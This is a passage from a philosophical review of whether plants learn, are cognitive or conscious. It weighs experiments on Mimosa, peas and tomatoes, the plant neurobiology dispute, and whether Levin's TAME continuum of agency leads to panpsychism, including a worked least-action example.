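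### Newer experiments with light, drought and sound

Vishton and Bartosh (2025), in *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, report a new kind of learning in the sensitive plant. They repeated a three-day cycle in which plants had light for half of each of the first two days and none on the third. Over about 15 days, the plants came to move more in the dark hours before light was due and less before a day without light. Vishton and Bartosh suggest that the plants were keeping track of how many times the light had come on.

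An internal rhythm of 72 hours could also explain this pattern, but counting better predicts what happened when the researchers changed the length of the days. When they shortened each day from 24 hours to 20, so that the whole cycle took 60 hours, the plants immediately followed the new pattern. When they varied the length of the days at random between 10 and 32 hours, the main pattern still appeared for days of 12 to 24 hours, though with more variation.

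Stored food might also explain the pattern. After two days of light, a plant may have more sugar than after one, and it might move less when its reserves are high. This explanation does not require counting, but it needs an addition to explain why the pattern took weeks to appear. Changing the brightness would distinguish the two explanations. Two dim days could supply the same total light as one bright day, so a plant that responded to its reserves should treat them as one day, while a plant that counted should treat them as two. If the plants counted, the experiment would show memory and learning but not what the movement was for, so it has little bearing on goals. Vishton and Bartosh ask for replication with additional controls.

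*Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* reports associative learning after a single training session that paired ultrasound with drought. Afterwards, one stimulus produced the same changes in gene activity as the other. Such changes can occur without any change in the plant's behaviour. Stress can also make an organism more sensitive to later stimuli, so testing for an association requires a control group that receives the same ultrasound and drought at unrelated times. If only the paired group's genes later respond to ultrasound, the result is evidence of an association, though not of a goal. An equally strong response in the control group would mean that the plants learned nothing from the pairing.

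The evidence is therefore strongest for a short-lived decline in the sensitive plant's folding, which several generations of researchers have observed, and weaker for memories that last a month. Associative learning in peas remains unconfirmed. None of the experiments on sensitive plants, peas or beans required a plant to abandon its usual response and reach the same result another way, so they did not test whether a goal model predicts behaviour better than a reflex model that includes some memory. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (2026) suggests that disputes about plants concern how to interpret the evidence more than the evidence itself. That fits its example of wounded *Arabidopsis* plants, whose calcium signals nobody seriously disputes, but not the peas, since the two laboratories could not get even their control seedlings to grow the same way.

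## The dispute over calling plants cognitive

For twenty years, arguments about plant cognition have often combined three questions: what the experiments show, whether to call plants cognitive, and whether plants have experiences. Better experiments on peas would not end the argument, because biologists who agree that a sensitive plant stops folding its leaves can still disagree about the other two questions. Some critics reject nearly everything the defenders of plant cognition say, while others object only to the inference from cognition to experience.

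### "Plant neurobiology" and its critics

In *Plant neurobiology* (2006), Brenner, Stahlberg and colleagues proposed a field to study how plants process information from their surroundings and coordinate behaviour across the whole organism. According to *Looking for keys in model organisms* (2026), they pointed out that plants send long-distance electrical signals and contain chemicals that nerve cells use in animals. They also compared the growth hormone auxin to a neurotransmitter, because they thought plant cells moved it in small packets called vesicles.

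In *Plant neurobiology: no brain, no gain?*, 36 plant scientists replied that there was no evidence of neurons, synapses or a brain in plants (Alpi, Amrhein and colleagues, 2007). Unlike neurotransmitters, auxin moves from cell to cell over long distances, and known transport proteins are enough to explain its speed. Many plant cells are also joined by plasmodesmata, fine channels through which electrical signals could pass directly, so the cells would not need a neurotransmitter. Alpi and colleagues accepted that plant cells produce action potentials, the brief electrical pulses that nerve cells also use, but denied that shared molecules and pulses imply similar organs.

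Supporters answered that neurons alone do not explain the minds of animals either, and some blamed the criticism on an old prejudice that plants are passive. The Society for Plant Neurobiology, founded in 2005, voted in 2009 to change its name to the Society of Plant Signaling and Behavior.

The anatomical objections are strong against the claim that plants have something like a brain. Some supporters had located a "brain-like command center" near the root tip. *Debunking a myth*, by Jon Mallatt and four other biologists, points out that in maize all the cells in this zone move out of it about every 4.7 hours, too quickly for lasting networks to form. But a plant could learn without neurons, so these objections do not settle whether plants are cognitive.

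### Taiz and colleagues on consciousness

By 2019 the dispute was mainly about whether plants have conscious experience. Six of the eight scientists who wrote *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (Taiz, Alkon and colleagues, 2019) had signed the 2007 letter. The paper relied on a survey in which Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt compared the brains and behaviour of many animals and drew up criteria for consciousness. Only vertebrates, arthropods (such as insects and crabs) and cephalopods (such as octopuses) met the criteria. Since plants have nothing comparable to even the simplest of these animals' brains, Taiz and colleagues put the likelihood that plants are conscious at "effectively nil".

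They added that plants do not need consciousness. Mental faculties take a lot of energy, and plants, which make their own food, neither chase prey nor run from predators. This makes it less likely that plants evolved such faculties, but how much less depends on what consciousness does for animals, which is disputed.

In *Experiment Rather Than Define* (2020), the philosopher Chauncey Maher replied that the main argument begs the question because Feinberg and Mallatt surveyed only animals, assuming that nothing else was conscious. Calvo and Trewavas made a similar charge of circularity in a letter. They also noted that biologists study living things without an agreed definition of life.

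Maher is right that a survey of animals cannot prove that plants lack experience, but it can be evidence that they do. Mallatt and colleagues observe that brain injuries diminish human consciousness, while the loss of other cells does not. If consciousness depends on a brain in the organisms we know most about, it is unlikely, though not impossible, in an organism without one.

### Learning in a spinal cord

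Monica Gagliano, who led the experiments on sensitive plants and peas, has argued that learning by association involves feelings, because the learner must value some things over others. Mallatt and colleagues think that no one has proven that peas learn this way, and that such proof would not show that peas have feelings.

Their best evidence comes from rats whose spinal cords were disconnected from the brain. One kind of shock to the tail makes the tail slower to flick away from heat. After researchers repeatedly gave a mild leg shock just before the tail shock, the leg shock alone had the same effect. The cord had learned by association, though most scientists think an isolated spinal cord feels nothing. In another experiment, an isolated cord learned to hold a leg up for longer to avoid a shock.

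So learning by association does not prove that a plant has experiences, but "It does not matter" goes slightly too far. Suppose someone starts with a 1 per cent probability that peas have experiences, and thinks that everything with experiences can learn by association, but so can half of the things without them. Confirming that peas learn this way would raise the probability to about 2 per cent. Someone who believes that every living cell is conscious would also reject the premise about the spinal cord.

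Mallatt and colleagues propose a harder test, in which an organism must find a goal without a trail of cues to follow. In an experiment they describe, a spider on top of a cylinder could see two perches, one holding prey sealed in clear plastic. To reach the prey, the spider had to climb down to where the prey was out of sight, then choose between two winding routes. The spiders usually took the correct route two to four times as often as the wrong one. No experiment on plants had removed the trail of cues in this way.

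If a plant passed the test, that would be strong evidence that it has a goal model. Passing would less clearly show that the plant has experiences, since a computer program could also store a map and plan a route from it. Mallatt and colleagues explicitly assume that organisms with detailed maps of their surroundings experience them.

### Segundo-Ortin and Calvo's defence

The philosophers Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo have defended plant cognition in the most detail. In *Are plants cognitive?* (2019), they answered the philosopher F. Adams, who had argued that plants and bacteria cannot be cognitive because they respond only to the here and now, in a fixed way. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo argued that plant behaviour resembles animal behaviour in many respects, so plants can literally be called cognitive agents. By cognition they mainly meant an organism's ability to maintain itself by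 dealing flexibly with its surroundings.

The reply succeeds against Adams if he meant that plants never change their responses. When a sensitive plant folds its leaves less after repeated drops, its response depends on the earlier drops as well as the present one. But this is evidence only of the flexibility found in the experiments, and a biologist could describe that as plasticity, as Okasha suggested for much of what people call agency.

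Segundo-Ortin and Calvo are more cautious about experience. In *Consciousness and cognition in plants* (2021), they say that if consciousness is a biological adaptation, scientists should not rule out in advance that plants evolved their own form of it. In *Plant Sentience* (2023), they invite scientists to investigate whether plants are sentient as rigorously as they do for animals.

Replies to Segundo-Ortin and Calvo's article object to it on different grounds. Bennett (2023), in *Cognition is not evidence of sentience*, allows that the way plants integrate complex information "could perhaps be described as cognition", but holds that no amount of cognition would be evidence of feeling. Carel ten Cate, who studies cognition in birds, disputes the earlier step of calling plants cognitive, arguing that Segundo-Ortin and Calvo use the word more loosely than animal researchers do and so make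 plants sound more complex than the findings justify. Dołȩga, Siekierski and Cleeremans (2023) ask for evidence of mechanisms as well as behaviour, specifically that plants have functional counterparts of whatever produces the behaviour in creatures that feel.

### The data, the word and the experience

The two sides still disagree in more recent papers. In *Plant intelligence dux*, a rebuttal of a critical history by Kingsland and Taiz, Trewavas (2024) accuses his opponents of exaggeration and error. He complains, for example, that they claim to know what a nineteenth-century botanist would have found repugnant. In the same year, critics of the theory that every cell is conscious stated in the subtitle of *Cell consciousness* that the theory lacks empirical evidence. *The CBC theory and its entailments* defends the theory and treats plant consciousness as one of its consequences.

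*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* defines cognition as the processes by which an organism integrates information and adjusts its later responses to its state, history and conditions. It defines intelligence more narrowly, as the ability to solve problems flexibly when more than one response is available. Neither definition implies experience.

| | Do the data show learning or flexible behaviour? | Is "cognition" the right word? | Would it show experience? |
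|---|---|---|---|
| Taiz and colleagues | learning is unproven | no | no |
| Mallatt and colleagues | learning is unproven | not their main question | no |
| ten Cate | less complex than the word suggests | not as animal researchers use it | a doubtful basis |
| Bennett | plants integrate complex information | perhaps | no |
| *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* | flexible behaviour, yes | yes, on its definition | not implied |
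| Segundo-Ortin and Calvo | yes | yes | worth investigating |
| *The CBC theory and its entailments* | yes | yes | plants are conscious anyway |

Taiz and colleagues therefore reject all three steps, while Bennett rejects only the last. A confirmed result with peas would answer some of Taiz and colleagues' objections but none of Bennett's.

Taiz and colleagues also treat "intelligence" and "cognition" differently. They accept that every organism is intelligent if intelligence means receiving and processing information, and remark that this definition could even include organelles, the working parts inside cells. But they object to "cognition" because people normally use it for conscious learning and comprehension. In that sense, a plant must be conscious to be cognitive, whereas under the 2026 review's definition it can be cognitive and feel nothing. Two people using these different definitions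 could therefore agree on the facts about plants but disagree about whether plants are cognitive.

Continuum accounts also use words that readers can take in more than one sense. A sensitive plant may have a little cognition in Levin's sense, which concerns only how a system processes information. But a reader who takes "cognition" to include understanding or feeling will think the claim attributes these to the plant, though nobody has measured them. It is safest for anyone who attributes cognition generously to state their definition and draw only the conclusions it supports.

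### Whether the idea led to new experiments

Alpi and colleagues said that a new field succeeds if it fosters new experimental approaches that build on solid earlier work. A year later, in *Plant neurobiology and green plant intelligence*, Struik, Yin and Meinke (2008) found the concepts of plant neurobiology useful for stimulating discussion but thought the field's added value to plant biology still had to be shown.

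It has passed part of that test. *Looking for keys in model organisms* credits new imaging techniques to researchers who compared auxin with neurotransmitters. These techniques, which included an antibody specific to one form of the hormone, revealed auxin collecting at the ends of cells near the root tip. Alpi and colleagues already knew of this work and thought it was weak evidence that vesicles carried the hormone, but that does not make the technique less useful.

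The pea experiment is a clearer case. It trained seedlings with a fan and a lamp to test whether they could learn as Pavlov's dogs did, so its design depended on the comparison with animals, whether or not its result proves correct.

In other cases the experiments came first. Trewavas recalls that in 1990 his group developed a way to detect changes in calcium inside plant cells. Touch or blue light changed the calcium level within an estimated tenth of a second, and the response looked very similar to the one in animals. He came to think of plants as intelligent only afterwards. Taiz and colleagues also praise uncontroversial work from both camps, such as studies of how the Venus flytrap "counts" touches to its trigger hairs, which a physiologist could do without any view on cognition.

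The philosopher David Colaço argues in *Why studying plant cognition is valuable, even if plants aren't cognitive* (2022) that research on plant cognition can be worthwhile whether or not plants are cognitive. Lee similarly argues in *What is cognitive about plant cognition* that a "cognitive stance" towards plants is valuable mainly for guiding the search for their abilities and what causes them. Both positions are consistent with requiring less evidence to test a hypothesis than to assert it.

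### Whether it lowered standards

Mallatt and colleagues accuse the defenders of piling speculation on speculation. They quote a passage by Calvo and two co-authors and mark every "might", "perhaps" and "could". They admit that the passage was meant to raise unanswered questions, but object that the three go on promoting the ideas as true. More seriously, they say that researchers who tried to train wild strawberries to associate richer soil with light or shade presented the study as a success even though some results were the opposite of those predicted.

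This is evidence of poor standards in particular papers. Showing that the cognitive framing caused the poor standards would require comparing these papers with other research on plant behaviour, for instance by counting how many used blind scoring or were successfully replicated. There are also signs of care among defenders of the framing, such as Calvo, whose MINT Lab reported its own difficulties in repeating the pea experiment.

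Mallatt and colleagues also fear that belief in plant consciousness could misdirect research money and lead to rules against invasive experiments on plants. Taiz and colleagues suspect that concern for the environment makes the belief attractive. Neither point bears on whether plants feel anything, but the possible harm is a reason to demand good evidence before accepting that they do.

### Whether "plants score low" is neutral

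A continuum account seems to avoid the dispute, since it can give plants a low score without deciding what to call them. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Rule out plant consciousness for the right reasons* (2019) does this with a five-layer scale. The top layer is the ability to assess one's own thinking, and the layer below it involves simulating possible actions before choosing one. Plants are mostly in the bottom layer, with perhaps some limited abilities from the second-lowest. Someone who thinks the bottom two layers are enough for consciousness can call plants conscious, but would then have to distinguish plant consciousness carefully from the animal kind.

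Researchers who disagree about whether plants are cognitive have no agreed measurement to refer to, unlike people who disagree about whether a lake is warm but agree that it is at 12°C. *A litmus test for plant consciousness* (2025) notes that plant neurobiology is still largely qualitative and has no single scale for comparing species or conditions. The paper proposes such a scale, but a critic would first want to know what it measures.

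If a score measures cognition, any value above zero implies that plants are slightly cognitive, which Taiz and colleagues deny. An assessor can avoid this by scoring a specific ability instead, such as how long a plant's response to being dropped stays weaker after training. Such a score leaves open whether the ability counts as cognition, but it still depends on disputed data. For example, a score for associative learning would be zero based on Markel's results with peas and higher based on Gagliano's, and the assessor can report both.

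A low score for any of these abilities is also no evidence about experience without a further argument that the two go together. *G. T. Fechner (1848)*, a 2026 paper on a nineteenth-century defender of plant sentience, offers the hypothesis that the two may be separate systems, and that plants might feel a great deal without any higher cognition. Someone who accepted this hypothesis could agree that plants score near the bottom for memory and planning but still deny that they have little experience.

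## Whether continuum accounts lead to panpsychism

A plant near the bottom of a scale of cognition still ranks above a stone, but it is less clear whether the stone ranks at zero. If nothing ranks at zero, a continuum account seems to imply panpsychism, the view that mentality is fundamental and found throughout nature.

Most panpsychists think that electrons have some form of experience, too simple for people to imagine, but not thoughts. They hold that human experience is somehow built from this simpler kind, so they don't have to explain how experience arose in a universe that had none.

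Panpsychists have to solve the combination problem, which is how many small minds could make a larger one. William James illustrated it in 1890 with twelve men who are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence. They stand close together and each thinks of his word as hard as he can, but nobody thinks of the whole sentence. In the same way, if each of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a brain had a tiny experience, it would not follow that anyone had a unified experience, such as enjoying a sunset. A panpsychist has to explain what joins these experiences in a brain, and why the same thing does not happen in a crowd or a pile of sand.

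SelfAwarePatterns' *Fundamental and naturalistic panpsychism* (2025) distinguishes two views called panpsychism. Fundamental panpsychists hold that consciousness is a simple, irreducible property of all matter. Naturalistic panpsychists think science can explain consciousness in physical terms, but that it is far more common than people assume. A naturalistic panpsychist could deny that electrons are conscious, and one reader of the post objected that the "pan" in "panpsychism" would then mean nothing.

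### Consciousness in TAME

Near the end of his 2022 paper, Levin suggests provisionally that consciousness comes in degrees, for the same reasons that cognition does. He thinks tissues pursue goals when they grow into a certain shape or change their gene activity, so he infers that they should have some consciousness too, if only very little. A human being would then be "a patchwork of many diverse consciousnesses", only one of which can usually talk.

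Levin contrasts TAME with "other panpsychist views" because it does not include the claim that mind is present regardless of a thing's structure. The word "other" suggests he counts TAME as panpsychist too. He also writes that there may be "no true '0' on the scale of consciousness in the universe", because even particles apparently have a minimal degree of goal-directedness. He thinks living organisation amplifies this goal-directedness but piling particles together does not, so a rock is no more conscious than a particle and probably less.

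These statements are hard to reconcile. If every particle has a trace of consciousness, then a thing's structure determines how much mind it has, but it has some mind whatever its structure. Levin said TAME did not claim this. He may not intend to assert both. He later calls it "a big open question" whether the continuum has a true zero or only infinitesimal levels. He also says that TAME is compatible with several views of consciousness, and that its practical value does not depend on these speculations.

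His writings suggest three ways of getting from a continuum of agency to panpsychism:

- Agency varies gradually, so the scale has no zero and everything has some mind.
- Minds developed gradually through evolution and in each embryo, so some mind was there from the start.
- Consciousness accompanies the pursuit of goals, and even particles pursue goals.

### Gradual change can start from zero

Learning that agency changes gradually doesn't tell us whether it ever reaches zero. The sea gets gradually shallower towards a gently sloping beach, and its depth reaches zero at the shore. Air pressure also falls gradually with height, by about half for every 5.5 kilometres, but in the simplest formula it never reaches zero.

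Eyesight is a biological example of a gradual change that started from zero. With a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, an animal can detect how bright its surroundings are, but not where the light comes from. If the patch lies in a shallow dent, the rim shades some of the cells when light comes from one side, so their signals carry a little information about direction.

Suppose light is equally likely to come from the left or the right. An animal with a flat patch can only guess, and is right half the time. The table shows how much information about direction the animal gains as the dent deepens.

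| How often the animal gets the side right | Information about direction, in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 51% | 0.0003 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

Each generation could detect the direction of light very slightly better than its parents, even though their distant ancestors could not detect it at all. This does not imply that the flat patch of light-sensitive cells could already detect shapes faintly.

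A panpsychist could reply that the patch responded to light, and that a stone does too, because it warms up in the sun. If we called this a minimal form of sight, everything could see, but we would learn nothing new about stones, and biologists would still need to explain how eyes differ from them. The blog SelfAwarePatterns makes a similar complaint about consciousness. If "conscious" covers mere interaction with the environment, the bottom layer of the blog's scale, then consciousness is everywhere, but people who wanted to understand human and animal consciousness understand it no better than before.

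The graded scales that researchers use for agency can also give some things a score of zero. A thermostat that isn't connected to a heater scores zero on MEG for controlling the room's temperature, and Levin himself refuses to attribute knowledge to a thermos. Neither example proves that the object has no goals of any kind.

### Whether a particle has a goal

To support the idea that the continuum of agency has no zero, Levin suggests that a minimal agent would need some freedom from local forces and an ability to pursue goals. He thinks single particles have both to a degree, because quantum events are not fully determined and because particles follow the principle of least action.

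The principle of least action does make it sound as though objects choose their paths. Suppose someone throws a one-kilogram ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later. To calculate the action of a possible flight, a physicist subtracts the ball's potential energy from its kinetic energy at each moment and adds up the results over the whole flight:

S = ∫ (½*mv*² − *mgh*) d*t*

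Here *m* is the ball's mass, *v* its speed, *h* its height and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, about 10 metres per second squared. If the ball's height after *t* seconds is *At*(2 − *t*), it reaches a maximum height of *A* metres after one second, and the action is (4*A*² − 40*A*)/3.

| Maximum height in metres | Action in joule-seconds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −32.0 |
| 5 | −33.3 |
| 6 | −32.0 |
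| 10 | 0 |

The real ball rises 5 metres, which gives the least action. Newton's laws give the same height, so we don't need to say that the ball compared the possible flights and chose the one with the least action. Gravity reduces the ball's upward speed by 10 metres per second every second, so a ball that comes back after two seconds must have started at 10 metres per second, and it rises 5 metres before it stops.

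The agreement holds for every possible flight of the ball. Add a small change ε*η*(*t*) to the path, where *η* is zero at the start and the end. To a first approximation, the action changes by

−ε ∫ (*mh*″ + *mg*) *η* d*t*

where *h*″ is the ball's acceleration. This is zero for every possible *η* only if *mh*″ = −*mg*, which is Newton's second law for a falling object. Replacing *mg* with another force that comes from a potential energy, such as the pull of a spring, gives the same result. The two descriptions therefore predict exactly the same trajectories.

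A particle should not be modelled as having a goal under the test that Levin applies to the thermos, because treating least action as its goal predicts its motion no better than the ordinary equations of motion do.

The ball also lacks persistence, which Levin uses as a mark of goal-directedness. If someone knocks it sideways in mid-air, it continues from its new position and velocity and lands somewhere else instead of returning to the thrower's hand. The hand appeared in the calculation only because the physicist put it there. A thermostat, by contrast, keeps heating the room towards the set temperature after somebody opens a window.

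Even the word "least" is misleading. Suppose a weight bobs on a spring and takes two seconds to go up and down. Over any stretch longer than one second, some nearby paths between the same two points have less action than the weight's real path. In general, the action is only stationary, meaning that tiny changes in the path make no difference to it to first order. Someone who thought the weight was trying to minimise its action would have to say that it kept failing, or else give it the odd goal of keeping its action stationary. That goal would fit the result for the same reason that the lectern's supposed desire to stay where it is fits its behaviour.

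A defender of Levin could point out that physicists find the principle very useful. When one pendulum hangs from another, for example, it is often easier to write down the energies than to track every force. If any usefulness were enough for agency, this might count. But the physicist benefits from the formula without supposing that a pendulum has information or preferences. Likewise, the electrician's advice about lightning worked just as well without the talk of wants and tricks.

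Quantum indeterminacy does not support attributing goals to atoms either. Suppose each of 100 radioactive atoms has an even chance of decaying within the next hour. Recording which ones decayed takes 100 bits, and attributing a goal to the atoms would not shorten the record. The atoms are unpredictable, as a tossed coin is, but neither pursues a goal.

### From gradual evolution to mind everywhere

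The argument from evolution is older than TAME. In the book that contains his example of the twelve men, James described evolutionists who argued that if evolution is to work smoothly, consciousness in some shape must have been present at the very origin of things. He rejected their theory because he did not think that small minds could combine. In outline, the argument is that people are conscious and each generation differs only slightly from its parents, so no conscious child had wholly unconscious parents. Repeating this step leads back to the first cells, and then to the chemicals that formed them.

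Dennett liked to discuss a parallel argument about mammals, which he took from the philosopher David Sanford. According to the argument, every mammal has a mammal for a mother, so if there have ever been any mammals, there must have been infinitely many. Since there have been only finitely many, there have never been any. Dennett answered that nobody should look for a first mammal. Over a very long time, animals that were clearly not mammals had descendants that clearly were, with many doubtful cases between them.

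Dennett thought about minds in the same way. In his account, comprehension grows out of "competence without comprehension", the ability to do something without understanding it. He also thought consciousness was a matter of what brains can do, such as notice, remember and report things. On this view, removing these abilities one at a time would leave less and less consciousness and finally none, though no single removal would switch it off. Dennett could therefore join Levin in calling cells agents without implying that electrons have experiences.

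Panpsychists have to explain why consciousness, unlike being a mammal, could not have come from things that lacked it. Some rely on the old principle that nothing can give what it does not have, but this is false of many properties. Water is liquid, for example, although no single water molecule is. Panpsychists answer that a liquid is just molecules sliding past one another, so someone who knew how the molecules moved could work out that the water would pour, but knowing how everything in a brain moves does not seem to tell anyone what pain feels like. They conclude that consciousness could not have come from wholly unconscious ingredients.

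Others rely on the claim that consciousness has no borderline cases. A very faint pain is still an experience, they say, and there is no halfway state between feeling something faintly and feeling nothing. If so, either some small change during evolution produced the first experience, or there was experience all along. Someone who also denies that a small physical change could produce experience must accept that the original chemicals had experiences. Adding these two premises makes the argument from gradual evolution valid.

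The psychologist Max Velmans comes close to holding both. Reber had proposed that consciousness first appeared in cells that had flexible walls and could move about. Velmans objects that this makes consciousness appear suddenly, a "miracle" that every such theory requires. To avoid the miracle, he suggests, one may need to assume that consciousness is primal, as physicists assume that matter and energy are. But he considers only a sudden start or no start at all. Dennett's gradual beginning is a third possibility, and to rule it out Velmans needs the premise that consciousness cannot have doubtful cases.

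Someone could also accept that experience is either present or absent and think that it began suddenly, as cooling water freezes. Levin allows that researchers might discover such a sharp transition, but he treats continuity as the null hypothesis and asks his opponents to name the bodily change that makes the difference. He also doubts that anyone can establish anything definitive about consciousness from the outside, so his opponents might be right and have no way to show it. The one test he mentions involves connecting people's brains to new devices, after which they might notice a sudden change in their own consciousness. But those people would already be conscious, so they could not report what it is like to go from no experience to some.

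### Livers and the lenses of ducks

Nicolas Rouleau and Levin took the argument further in *Brains and Where Else?* (2025). They argue that many of the mechanisms in brains are older than neurons, which implies that minds may have existed before brains. According to a SelfAwarePatterns post, they suggest that even the liver could be conscious. In a passage from their conclusion, quoted in the comments on that post, they say that "a kind of panpsychism" should be the baseline assumption because these mechanisms go back to "precellular material".

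Shared mechanisms are some reason to look for shared abilities, but the same part can do different things in different places. In a duck's eye, the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase is one of the main proteins that make the lens clear, but it also helps process sugar in tissues that cannot see. Similarly, liver cells have ion channels much like those in neurons, but this does not show that a liver feels anything. It matters how the parts are organised, as Levin said when he distinguished TAME from other panpsychist views.

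Rouleau and Levin also argue that several popular theories of consciousness, taken literally, apply to quite simple systems. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. SelfAwarePatterns points out that a local computer network does something similar, since one machine can send a message to all the others. A supporter of the theory can reply that it was meant to cover only creatures with bodies, senses, memories and imagination, and that a network lacks most of these.

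The blog acknowledges a problem with this reply, which is that the more of that background a theorist requires, the fewer animals qualify. A theorist who wants to include all animals may have to drop imagination and detailed memories, and many other things, living and non-living, may then meet the remaining conditions. This is a good argument that consciousness could be more common than people think, but it doesn't support the claim that electrons are conscious, since they have neither senses nor memory.

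Davoody Beni and Pietarinen (2026), in *TAMING of the abrupt emergence*, defend a more modest conclusion, the continuity of mind, which they call a "loosely panpsychist tenet". They start from the worry that consciousness emerges too abruptly in Dennett's account of how comprehension grows out of competence, and they use TAME to reconstruct the argument from continuity. They also recognise many kinds of collective intelligence in the course of evolution, and they add that the argument holds whether natural selection or an engineer produced the minds.

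Someone who believes that minds developed smoothly, and that groups of cells were intelligent long before there were brains, need not claim anything about particles, and so avoids most of the objections to panpsychism. But Dennett could accept nearly all of this too, since he also denied that comprehension appeared suddenly. The view supports panpsychism in the strict sense only if the continuity extends back before the first living things, and the smoothness of later evolution does not show that it does.

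### Consciousness and the pursuit of goals

The remaining argument, which does not depend on evolution, starts from Levin's view that consciousness accompanies certain processes that use energy to reach goals. If particles also pursue goals in a minimal way, they may have a minimal consciousness. The principle of least action does not show that particles have goals, as discussed earlier, and this is much of the case against the argument. But someone could drop the claim about particles and still conclude that thermostats feel something, so the link between goals and consciousness also needs testing.

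Levin's best evidence about consciousness comes from general anaesthesia. He finds it remarkable that a patient's cells all stay healthy while the larger Self is "simply gone", and that the same Self, with its memories, comes back afterwards. Yet the patient's body goes on regulating many things, including blood sugar, and Levin says some parts of the patient can even continue to learn. So a body can pursue goals without the person feeling anything.

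He could answer that the processes regulating the patient's blood sugar have a faint consciousness of their own, which the patient cannot report. This fits his picture of a person as a patchwork of consciousnesses. But then no observation of an unconscious patient could count against the link between goals and consciousness, because any process that continued could have experiences that nobody reports.

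In a more recent Substack post, *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, Levin argues that we should take consciousness in other organs seriously for the same reasons that we attribute it to other people. He says that you do not feel your liver being conscious, but you do not feel him being conscious either. He is right that not feeling someone else's experience is no evidence that they have none, but it is also no evidence that they have any. We infer that other people are conscious partly because they describe their experiences and have brains like ours, and neither is true of a liver.

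### How small minds would join

Anyone who thinks that cells have a little consciousness faces a version of the combination problem, even if they say nothing about particles. In TAME, Levin proposes that cells form a larger Self by sharing signals through gap junctions, which are channels between neighbouring cells. These signals carry no label showing which cell they came from, so a cell cannot tell a neighbour's memory of an event from its own. Connected cells therefore come to share information and can work towards larger goals. Levin notes that general anaesthetics block gap junctions, which fits the disappearance of the larger Self under anaesthesia.

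This might explain how many small agents become one large agent, and an experimenter could test it by blocking the channels and seeing whether the cells still cooperated. But it does not explain why the cells' experiences, if they have any, should become one experience. If James's twelve men passed notes until each had the whole sentence, each man would think the sentence, but the group would not become a thirteenth thinker.

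Levin rejects one form of the question, which asks where in the brain everything "comes together", as a pseudo-problem. He replies that if the place may be about 140 millimetres wide, the answer is the whole brain. If it has to be smaller, someone could propose the pineal gland, which is about 7 millimetres wide, but the same question would then arise inside the gland, and so on down to molecules. This is a good reason not to look for a single central spot, but the combination problem would remain even if everyone agreed on the whole brain, because it concerns how the joining happens and not where.

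### Levin's later metaphysics

In his later writing, Levin avoids the problem by denying that smaller minds combine into larger ones. The Substack post compares a body to an ecosystem that contains huge numbers of simple minds, some of middling complexity and perhaps one on a human scale. He admits that he can't yet answer some deep questions about this, presumably including why a human body should have about one human-scale mind rather than several.

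In the same post he writes that "consciousness goes all the way down", which sounds like panpsychism, but he calls his model dualist because he locates minds outside the physical world instead of in every piece of matter. The preprint *Ingressing Minds* (2025) sketches this framework, in which minds are patterns in a realm like the one where Platonists place mathematical truths, and enter the physical world through suitable bodies. It presents the framework as an alternative to the view that genes and environment, with some help from emergence and complexity, account for what minds can do. He says that parents and engineers build something through which consciousness can act, and do not make consciousness itself.

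Levin starts from the idea that some mathematical facts help explain physical events but do not depend on physics. One example is Feigenbaum's constant, about 4.669, which describes how systems of many kinds become chaotic and would be the same if gravity were stronger or weaker. He then supposes that some patterns in this realm of mathematical facts are active and have varying degrees of skill at reaching goals, and that these patterns are minds.

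Many mathematicians would accept the starting point, but the supposition goes much further. A bridge with triangular braces is stable partly because a triangle with sides of fixed length cannot change shape, whereas a square can lean over. Levin defines a cause as the most insightful explanation of an event, and that fact about triangles belongs in the best explanation of why the bridge stands, but the triangle has no desire for the bridge to stand. He also uses a second definition, on which A causes B if altering A would have made B different. This definition is hard to apply to mathematical truths because nobody can alter one to see what happens.

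Levin cites as evidence new organisms built in laboratories, which behave in ways their ancestors were never selected for. TAME suggests a less extravagant explanation. According to the paper, a tadpole that grows with an eye on its tail can still see because cells can solve problems in unfamiliar arrangements. Those abilities evolved for other purposes, and they may also explain the new organisms' behavior.

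Schleisman and Levin (2026), in *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, question whether consciousness depends on complexity at all. They tell researchers who hope to detect consciousness in machines that the evidence linking it to complexity is "tenuous". They cite Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and later wrote eloquently about her rich inner life. They also cite a woman known as EG, who was born without her left temporal lobe, a part of the brain that is usually very important for language, yet learned Russian well enough to dream in it. They suggest that consciousness may be an agentic "force" that uses whatever cognitive, biological or inorganic mechanisms are available.

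Keller's senses were limited, but nothing in her story suggests that the rest of her brain was simple. EG was missing one part of a very complex brain. These cases show that consciousness does not need normal senses or a standard brain, but not that it can exist without a brain. Schleisman and Levin themselves mention that the brainstem, which keeps track of the state of the body, could explain these cases. All these people had a working brainstem, and Schleisman and Levin know of nobody who has reached adulthood without one. If consciousness depends on the brainstem, panpsychism is false.

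Their suggestion also weakens the link between agency and consciousness in TAME, where living organisation scales up the faint sentience of particles. If consciousness does not increase with cognitive complexity, then we can infer little about how much a system feels from its place on the axis of persuadability. A flatworm could rank far below a person and still feel just as much, or it could feel nothing despite ranking far above a thermostat.

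The experiments that place a pigeon on that axis would give the same results whether its mind arose in its brain, entered from elsewhere or was built from the minds of its particles. Levin says in his Substack post that he makes no strong claims about consciousness because it does not yet affect his laboratory's experiments much.
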